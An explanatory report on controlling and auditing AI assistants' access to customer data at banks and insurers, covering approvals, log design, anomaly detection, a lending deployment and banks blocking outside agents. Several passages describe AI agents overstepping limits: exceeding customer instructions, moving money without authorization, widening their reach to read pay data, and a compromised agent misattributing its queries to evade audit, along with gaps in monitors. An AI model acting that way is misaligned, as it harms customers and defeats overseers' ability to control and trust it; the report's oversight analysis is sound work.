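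The person who approves a request has to be independent of the person who makes it. A junior employee may find it hard to refuse a manager's request, and two bribed colleagues could approve each other's searches. The firm should also prevent the approver from letting her own AI assistant accept requests with her permissions. Otherwise, one assistant might request a customer's file and another approve the request without either employee having looked at it.

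Approval by a second person takes time, and sometimes nobody will be available to give it. The safest default is for the assistant to do what it can with the data it is already allowed to read and leave the rest undone. In the case of the repair letter, it could write the draft, leave a gap for the reason for the delay, and tell the handler which message it would need to open to fill the gap.

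## What can logs and monitoring show?

Most of an assistant's data access will happen without anyone's approval. A firm therefore needs logs to show what the assistant read, and monitoring to flag access that somebody should examine.

### A useful log entry

For the broad version of the repair letter, one entry might contain:

```
time:          2026-10-06 10:42:07
user:          claims handler H-118
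assistant:     claims assistant, version 4.2
request:       "Write to Mrs Okafor about the delayed repair"
purpose:       repair correspondence
case:          M-20718
tool call:     get_claims(customer_id="C-5512", fields="*")
records read:  M-20718, M-11302, M-08847, M-03190
fields read:   all 60, including medical notes and bank details
policy:        claims access rule, version 12
result:        allowed; 240 field values returned
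```

A reviewer could see from this entry that the request concerned one claim but the assistant read four. The entry names the fields but leaves out their contents, because copying the medical note into the log would give the insurer another copy to protect.

The software, not the assistant, should supply these details, as with an approval prompt. The database can list what it returned. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about the code that runs around a model and carries out its tool calls. A firm that doesn't capture the evidence there loses it.

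*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five dimensions of auditability. Three of them concern whether the firm can recover the agent's actions, check them against policy and attribute responsibility, and these depend largely on what each log entry contains. The other two, coverage of the agent's whole life cycle and the integrity of the evidence, depend on the log as a whole, since a complete entry for one query is little help in reviewing another that was never logged.

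According to Microsoft's documentation, the Copilot log has fields for the user, the agent and its version, and the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed. For each resource, the log can include a sensitivity label, any policy that blocked access, and whether the attempt succeeded. The common fields do not include a purpose or a case number, and they identify a whole document, not the part Copilot used. They hold reference numbers for the user's prompt and the response, but not the text. Microsoft has a separate tool that attempts to retrieve that text for agents built in Copilot Studio.

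Other log designs don't record which data an agent read. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log record for agents that pass work to each other, with fields for the calling agent, its permissions and the outcome, but none for the records an agent read.

A log may also omit file access that it should record. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a fault that let Copilot use a file without recording the file's name. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft fixed the fault on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. Before the fix, a bank that searched its logs to find out who had used a client's file could have received incomplete results without knowing it.

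### When the log shows only the user's name

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that systems often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it. If the log showed only the handler's name beside Mrs Okafor's old injury claim, a manager could not tell whether the handler, the assistant or a planted instruction was responsible for the access.

He could not work it out from the pattern of activity either. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on employees' computers, points out that an agent does what its user asked with the user's rights. In one of its tests, an agent and an ordinary program ran the same script in the same way. Detection rules based on behaviour alone could only flag both or neither.

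If a system does record the assistant, an investigator may still have to combine several logs. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, staged a case in which an agent sent an email about an invoice on his behalf. He traced it through three logs:

1. The email log named both him and the agent, but the network address it gave belonged to Microsoft.
2. A log of requests to Microsoft's data services gave the address the request had really come from. He matched the two entries by their request and token numbers.
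3. The sign-in log gave the agent's name and showed that it had received a token to act for him.

No single field in the third log shows that the agent was acting for a user. Graeber inferred it from a combination of two values, which he learned to recognize by reproducing each type of sign-in.

Microsoft states that its audit logs do not distinguish agent identities from other types by default, although some of its records have a field that marks agents. It also says administrators can filter the sign-in logs to show only agents. But Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules don't recognize the new values for agents, so a firm has to update those rules.

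Even a log that names the assistant may not show which task a query belonged to. For example, the handler might request the repair letter and, a few seconds later, a summary of all Mrs Okafor's claims for a colleague. The assistant needs the injury claim for the summary but not for the letter. If it works on both at 10:42, a log entry with only the user, the assistant and the time does not show whether it had a good reason to open the injury claim.

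Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that, for any log without a field for the task, an investigator can divide the entries among tasks in more than one way, and nothing in the log shows which division is right. Session numbers do not solve this, because one task may span several sessions. The assistant may start a new session when it retries a step, and so may a second agent that takes over part of the work.

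Mishra and Sharad also simulated three kinds of work and tried to reconstruct each task from trace numbers, which link a request to the calls it sets off. This method recovered a median of 6% of a task's events in work with parallel searches, 4% in work with many retries, and 100% in the third kind, where each task happened to produce a single connected trace. They chose conditions that make reconstruction hard, so the low figures show how badly the method can fail but don't measure how often it would fail in a claims department.

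Their solution is a gateway between the agent and its tools that attaches a task number to every call. The gateway has to create the number itself, since a compromised agent could otherwise attribute its queries to a harmless task. In a small trial, the extra information took up 247 bytes per event, which would be about 247 megabytes for a million queries. Their seven minimum fields cover the task, user, agent, tool and type of action, but not the record accessed. An insurer would have to log the record and which of its fields were accessed to detect over-access.

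### One case number from start to finish

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents they deployed to carry out identity checks, known as "know your customer" (KYC) checks, on applicants for a US consumer credit product. Before that, staff and fixed rules handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. Reviewers worked in several systems and wrote unstructured notes, so the lender could reconstruct the reasons for only some decisions, although US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit.

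In the new system, a coordinating agent directs other agents that verify identity documents, retrieve credit bureau data, check which payment policy applies and decide whether the applicant needs further verification. The model never receives the original documents. Software extracts the necessary fields and removes personal details or replaces them with placeholders. The key to the placeholders stays inside the lender's systems. Every tool call must include the case number.

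Five rules govern each case:

1. Every significant step carries the same case number.
2. An agent can use only the tools that its role and the type of work allow.
3. Any policy it applies must be the approved version currently in force.
4. No original document or personal detail reaches the model.
5. The firm can reconstruct the whole basis for the decision from the case number alone.

In the published design, a program collects all the log entries under the case number and checks them against the rules before a decision takes effect. The entries are numbered in order, so a missing one leaves a gap. If the evidence is incomplete or a step broke a rule, the case goes to a person. The lender adopted parts of this design only after problems had appeared.

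About four in five cases now finish the same day, and the rest go to human reviewers, who complete them within a week. Most applicants get an answer sooner, but some whose cases go to review may wait longer than the two to three days that were typical before. The paper doesn't say how many cases these figures are based on.

### What went wrong in the deployment

The agents first ran on service accounts that could do far more than any single case required. The lender's permissions system was designed for human employees with defined duties and could not limit an account to one agent's task. Access reviewers found permissions that no role justified. These counted as a finding whether or not anyone had misused them, because the lender had to show that an agent could not exceed its task.

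The lender's first tool logs were good enough for fixing software faults but did not include the case number, so an auditor who started with a rejected applicant could not reliably find the searches and policy checks behind the decision. To fix this, the lender had to change every existing tool to accept the number, then test and validate each one again. Guda and colleagues call this a substantial change but do not say how much time or money it took. An insurer could avoid some of that work by making the case number a requirement before it builds or buys the tools.

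The most consequential failure involved an outdated policy. The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept demanding it until a reviewer approved the new text for their document store. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The paper inconsistently describes the approval stage as both the cause of the delay and the remedy that followed.

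A log could have recorded the policy's version number in each of these cases without revealing the problem, because the old version was still the latest approved one. Guda and colleagues suggest treating a new version that awaits approval as a warning. Affected cases would then go to a person instead of running under the old policy.

The paper's third negative result concerns people the system could not serve. Applicants needed both a working mobile number and a working email address for the security check, and about one in nine had only one of the two. The lender considered a separate route for these applicants but rejected it, partly because it would have cost more than the product could support. They never became cases, so the same-day completion rate of four in five excludes them. With them included, the rate is nearer 71%. A log organized by case number could easily miss such a group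 because there is no case to attach an entry to.

All of this comes from the people who built the system. They do not name the lender, and its records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the results. They have published a version of the software, but it runs on invented data, so outsiders can use it only to confirm that the rules work as described.

The paper also contains a proof that the final check passes a case exactly when all five rules hold. The proof assumes that every tool call and every use of the model goes through the controlled route and reaches the log, that nobody can alter the log, and that the permissions and policy records are correct. If a developer's script called a tool directly, the call would not be logged, and the check could approve a case that broke the rules.

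Even with a complete log, the check would not detect over-access. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that an agent does not break the second rule when it uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose. Their published procedure also logs a hash of each request and response, which is a short code computed from the contents. The hash can show whether someone has altered a saved copy, but not which fields the agent received.

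The deployment is a better guide to keeping records than to supervising a handler's assistant. Its agents worked under service accounts and followed a set sequence for one applicant at a time, while a handler can ask her assistant almost anything, including questions that aren't about a particular case.

### Finding improper queries among ordinary ones

Nobody can read a million log entries a day, so a firm may use software to flag unusual access. The difficulty is that improper queries may be rare. Suppose an insurer's assistants make 1,000,000 queries a day, of which 1,000 are improper, and a detector catches 90% of the improper ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

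```
true alerts:   90% of 1,000   =   900
false alerts:  1% of 999,000  = 9,990
```

Only about one alert in twelve would be right, and the detector would still miss 100 improper queries. At five minutes per alert, investigators would need more than 900 hours a day. Reducing the rate of false alarms would help far more than catching the last 100:

| Ordinary queries wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
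|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

We found no published test of such a detector on AI assistants' queries of customer data. The nearest is *StepShield* (2026), which tested monitors on the actions of agents, some of which had gone rogue. The best monitor, a language model acting as a judge, caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts were correct, because 8.1% of the test cases were rogue. At the insurer's rate of one in 1,000, a monitor with the same accuracy would produce 954 correct alerts and almost 56,000 false ones per million cases, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

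Tests on detecting human misconduct, also with artificial data, show that a single accuracy score can hide many false alarms. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), two language models that looked for disloyal employees had the same overall score, but one had a false-positive rate of 2.1% and reported three people, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and reported 41. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 found all four threats in a set of 385 log entries but also flagged 39 harmless ones. An insurer should ask a vendor for the false-alarm rate on ordinary work, then measure that rate on its own work.

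The rate of one improper query in 1,000 is an assumption, and it is more realistic for deliberate snooping than for over-access. If assistants read more than they need in 20% of queries, the same detector would produce 180,000 true alerts and 8,000 false ones. Nearly all the alerts would be correct, but there would be too many to investigate one by one. The insurer would do better to group them by cause, such as searching by customer number instead of claim number, and fix the tool.

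A detector also needs a baseline for normal activity, and an assistant changes that baseline. A handler who used to open 30 files a day might appear to open 300 once she has an assistant. If the firm raised its alert threshold to allow for this, an employee like the one at Intesa Sanpaolo, who averaged 14 improper look-ups on the days he was active, would be harder to detect.

Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing an agent's later actions in a task with its first ones instead. In their example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent starts with the sales figures but later reads a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a large chat channel. Their detector would flag the task because its reach had expanded without a new approval. They describe the method but don't test it. It would probably miss the repair letter, because the assistant's first query in that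 case is the broad one, so the medical notes would already be part of the baseline.

If every log entry included a case number, the insurer could use a simpler check. A program could test whether each record the assistant read belonged to the case it was working on, and whether each field was on the list agreed for that kind of task. For the repair letter, it would flag the three earlier claims, the medical notes and the bank details without having to estimate what is normal. If somebody had approved a wider search, the program could find the approval in the log and raise no alert.

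*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that an action can appear compliant even when the steps that led to it include unnecessary tool use. Reviewers should therefore trace a sample of tasks from the request to the result. They should also ask why the user was working on each case. A handler who wanted to read about a neighbour could open his claim before asking the assistant for a summary, and every line of the log would match the claim she had open.

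## What have banks and insurers put into practice?

Three large US banks, BNY, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, give staff AI tools that work with company systems or data. Public accounts describe the functions of these tools better than the limits placed on them.

### AI tools for bank staff

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that some AI agents in financial services had company logins, as employees do. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which summarizes the report, describes two kinds of agent at BNY. One finds weaknesses in the bank's computer systems, writes code to fix them and submits the code to a manager for approval. The other checks payment instructions. BNY does not give the agents broad access to company information.

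These jobs suit a login with narrow permissions because, unlike a claims handler's assistant, an agent that checks payment instructions needs the same kinds of data every day. PYMNTS does not describe what BNY logs.

The reported approval step covers only the code. It is unclear whether the payment agent can clear an instruction alone or only flag problems for an employee. An employee can correct a mistaken flag but may never look at an instruction that the agent wrongly cleared.

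JPMorgan Chase's general chatbot was available to 230,000 employees by mid-2025. The bank's staff platform, LLM Suite, helps employees write emails, analyse contracts and do research. The bank was connecting the platform to more of its internal data and building agents for particular groups of jobs. According to PYMNTS, it had not settled how much those agents could access and planned to decide case by case, though it may have settled this since.

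Tailoring agents to job groups would keep a contract lawyer's agent out of a trader's records. But access would still depend on role, and it is unclear whether the bank also limits its agents by task or how it handles approval and logging.

Wells Fargo's AI Teammate is closer to the financial adviser's assistant in the earlier examples. The bank launched it in July to connect advisers, client associates and support teams to the information, tools and workflows they use every day (Wells Fargo, 2026). It is part of Advisor Gateway, desktop software that opens more than 200 tools, including systems for client accounts, client reviews and moving money, according to Wells Fargo (2026).

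AI Teammate may not be able to use the money-movement tool even if the adviser can. It might prepare a transfer, or it might only take the adviser to the right screen. It is also unclear whose permissions it uses, which actions need approval and what the bank logs. A firm planning a similar assistant should decide separately what the assistant may read and what it may change, because the adviser can do both from the same desktop.

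Insurers can buy assistants such as Guidewire's ProNavigator, which restricts access to documents by role. The insurer decides what each role may open, so how it sets up such a product matters as much as the product itself.

### A prototype for underwriters

Underwriters decide whether to insure an applicant and at what price. Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, describe a system that does much of the paperwork before that decision for commercial property and vehicle insurance. It is a prototype, and the two independent researchers tested it on 20 invented applications. An application goes through these steps:

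1. Agents on the insurer's own computers read the application and extract details such as the size of the fleet and the drivers' violations.
2. Three more local agents score different risks. Depending on the application, they can look up flood maps, driving records or business credit.
3. A cloud model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the scores without names or details of violations, and combines them.
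4. Software on the insurer's computers checks the application against ten underwriting rules.
5. If the application passes, cloud agents look for gaps in the cover and suggest a price range. If it fails, an underwriter takes over.

The pricing agent cannot start until an application has passed the rules check. In one test, a courier company with three vans applied for cover. Its main driver had three serious violations, and the rules stop any application in which a driver has two or more within three years. The prototype sent the case to an underwriter without calculating a price. When the researchers gave the whole application to Claude Sonnet in a single prompt, the model missed the problem and quoted $5,200.

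Six of the ten rules are hard stops like this one. Ordinary code applies them, so the same extracted figures always produce the same result. A small local model, Gemma 2, applies the other four, which produce warnings.

Singh and Bhowmick compared the prototype with the single prompt and with a simpler sequence of agents that checked the rules last. The table shows how many decisions were correct:

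| Type of application | Prototype | Single prompt | Rules checked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple approval | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Warning | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Hard stop | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Low confidence, so a person should decide | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The single prompt therefore made one more correct decision overall than the prototype, while the prototype handled only one more hard stop correctly. A better argument for the prototype is that an insurer can read the code for a hard stop and know what it will do. Checking the rules last may not have caused the third system's poor score, because that system also lacked the look-up tools and ran entirely in the cloud.

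The look-up tools in the prototype return random, invented data. The hard stops don't use these tools and rely on the application instead. If the courier company had left its driver's violations off the form, the rule would have missed them. Singh and Bhowmick plan to make the rules use verified records. One expert set the correct answers for the test, so another underwriter might disagree with some of them.

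Some of the limits on data would be useful in a staff assistant. Each agent has its own look-ups, and the type of application determines which tools are available, so a vehicle application can't use the flood and wildfire tools. The claim on the handler's screen could limit her assistant in much the same way. Keeping names on site also reduces what the cloud provider receives. It does not stop a local agent from reading more of an application than it needs, and the researchers did not test whether agents did this.

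The prototype logs each tool call's time, inputs, outputs and duration, and whether it succeeded. An insurer could use the logged outputs to find calls that returned more data than needed, but those outputs would include driving records.

Applications that pass every check receive a final decision without human review. Those with a confidence score below 0.80 go to an underwriter, along with the evidence and any rule they broke. The process took about four and a half minutes on average, compared with about 40 minutes by hand and six seconds for the single prompt. The 40-minute figure comes from a published industry benchmark, not a trial with underwriters.

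### Customers who send their own agents

Banks have said much more publicly about agents they do not control. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can manage a customer's spending. Some customers gave AI agents their banking usernames and passwords. In October, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citi announced that they would not let such agents log in as the customer.

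Reports differ on how many firms blocked outside AI agents. The National Law Review (2026) puts the number at four in its text, but its table lists three blocks and describes Wells Fargo as having none. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* also counts four firms, with Bank of America as the fourth. Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access while it worked out who would be liable for their payments, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). The bank also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Morgan Stanley then also began blocking outside agents.

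A bank can both refuse agents and make customers responsible for them. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible in March, seven months before the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the refusal. Chase treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, and she is responsible even if the agent misunderstands her or exceeds the authority she gave it. She must monitor the agent, and Chase may cut it off at any time without notice.

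If a customer asks an agent to check whether her salary has arrived, and the agent also moves $2,000 to an account at another bank without her authorization, Chase's terms treat the transfer as hers. Federal law may still protect her. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that such terms do not automatically override consumer protections for unauthorized electronic transactions.

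Citi (2026) added a section on AI agents to its online agreement in November. The section warns customers against using outside agents and makes them responsible for what those agents do.

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. According to the National Law Review, they permit agents at the customer's own risk and treat every transaction by an agent as authorized. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is slightly more cautious, stating that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's. The bank also reserves the right to block certain tools. Unlike the other banks, Wells Fargo has not imposed a general ban.

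There is little evidence of harm so far. Axios reported that some agents appeared to exceed their instructions, but there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks roughly 10 to 20 attempts a week, a small number for a firm with $13.3 trillion in client assets.

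### Why the agent looks like the customer

An agent that logs in with a customer's password receives all the customer's permissions, has no limits of its own and leaves no separate audit trail, according to the National Law Review. The password proves only that whoever is logging in knows it. Unlike a token for delegated access, a password login has no field for identifying the agent.

Banks can also check how a visitor moves through their website and which device it uses. Ordinary bots navigate differently from people and don't use the customer's device, according to Digital Transactions (2026). An agent that works in the customer's own browser would be using the customer's device, and a capable one may also navigate more like a person. Schwab's blocks show that firms can detect some agents, but not how many get through.

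Even a bank that detects an agent may not know what the customer wanted. One of Reuters' sources said a bank cannot automatically call the access unauthorized if the customer shared her login willingly. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal that an agent is acting for a customer. That would help with identity, but the bank would still need to know whether the customer had asked for a balance or a transfer.

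Banks already have a better arrangement for human helpers than for AI agents that use a customer's password. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) requires anyone who helps with a customer's account to have their own username and password. The customer can allow a helper only to view the account or also to make transactions, and can later end the appointment. She remains responsible for what the helper does, much as she would be for an AI agent. But the bank can tell the customer and the helper apart and can limit what the helper does, and it can do neither with an agent that has her password.

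### What customers can still connect

JPMorgan Chase and Citi still let customers share some account data through approved open banking providers. These providers, such as Plaid, retrieve the data through a connection the bank accepts. The access is read-only, so an assistant could work out a budget from the data but could not pay a bill.

Schwab is developing connections based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI applications to outside tools and data. A customer's agent could retrieve balances and research but not move money. International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that Schwab would set this limit through permissions, because MCP does not by itself make a connection read-only.

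Read-only access prevents unwanted payments, but it does not limit an agent to the data it needs. A year of transactions can reveal a customer's medical treatment or religion, and an agent that only needs today's balance may be able to read all of it. Access can also last much longer than the task. A session scoped to one question would end within minutes, but customers who connect Chase accounts to Empower's financial dashboard may be able to choose six months, one year or "always", according to Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes*.

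US rules on this sharing are unsettled. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share data for free with third parties the customer had authorized. A federal court blocked the bureau from enforcing the rule, and the bureau is now revising it. According to the National Law Review, the open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorized representative. The answers could determine whether an AI agent has a right to use these connections, and at what price.

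### The banks' commercial interest

Banks also have a financial reason to keep outside agents from moving money. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. An agent could compare rates every day and move a customer's spare cash to the account with the best rate.

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings, according to The Paypers. That is an extreme case, because customers would leave some of this money where it is for everyday payments.

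Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called fears of an AI-driven loss of deposits "completely overdone", according to Pan (2026) in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*. He pointed out that customers can already move their money online quickly. But many don't bother, and an agent would remove the effort. Danny Lohrfink, co-founder of the software company Wealth.com, argues in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that banks benefit from this friction. He also thinks agents should not make transfers unsupervised, so he accepts both the commercial and the security explanation for blocking them.

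JPMorgan Chase and Schwab are building their own tools. JPMorgan's Smart Cash is designed to sweep customers' cash, and Schwab's assistant, Charley, answers questions and does some administrative tasks. A bank can limit and monitor its own tool more easily than an outside one, and it can choose which accounts the tool can recommend.

The security risk does not require a complete ban on payments by agents. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Robinhood, a US broker, offers agent accounts with separate funds, limits and a kill switch. The customer still bears the risk. According to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks wants banks to support customer-directed agents, with read-only access as an interim step. He cites American Express, whose connection to Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access.

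A bank could similarly let an agent prepare a transfer and have the customer approve the amount and recipient in the bank's own app. This would deal with much of the security problem, but it would also make it easier for customers to move their deposits elsewhere. If banks still refused this arrangement once they could run it safely, the commercial explanation for their refusal would be more convincing.

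### The cases compared

| Case | Identity | Scope | Approval | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNY's agents | Company logins reported | No broad access to company-wide information | A manager approves code fixes; unclear for payment checks | Unclear |
| JPMorgan Chase's staff agents | Unclear | Decided case by case, as of June 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Wells Fargo's AI Teammate | Unclear | Part of a desktop with over 200 tools; its own access is unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
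| Underwriting prototype | Separate agents; no real logins tested | Set look-ups for each agent; names stay on site | An underwriter takes cases that fail the rules or have low confidence | Inputs and outputs of every tool call |
| Customer's agent with her password | The customer's | Everything she can do online, unless the bank blocks the agent | Depends on the agent and the bank's checks on payments | No separate trail for the agent |
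| Open banking connection | An approved provider | Read-only account data | The customer consents in advance | Unclear |
| Schwab's planned connection | Unclear | Balances and research, but no transfers | Unclear | Unclear |

The evidence on how well these controls work comes from the people who designed or run them, so none of it is independent. PYMNTS gives no test results for BNY's access limits or its approval step. Schwab's figure for blocked agents leaves out any that Schwab failed to detect. The builders of the lender's identity-check agents also describe their own system, but they report more failures than any of these banks do.

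The underwriting prototype is the easiest for outsiders to check, because Singh and Bhowmick have released the code, the rules and the invented applications. An insurer could repeat the hard-stop tests and add a case in which the applicant leaves a conviction off the form.
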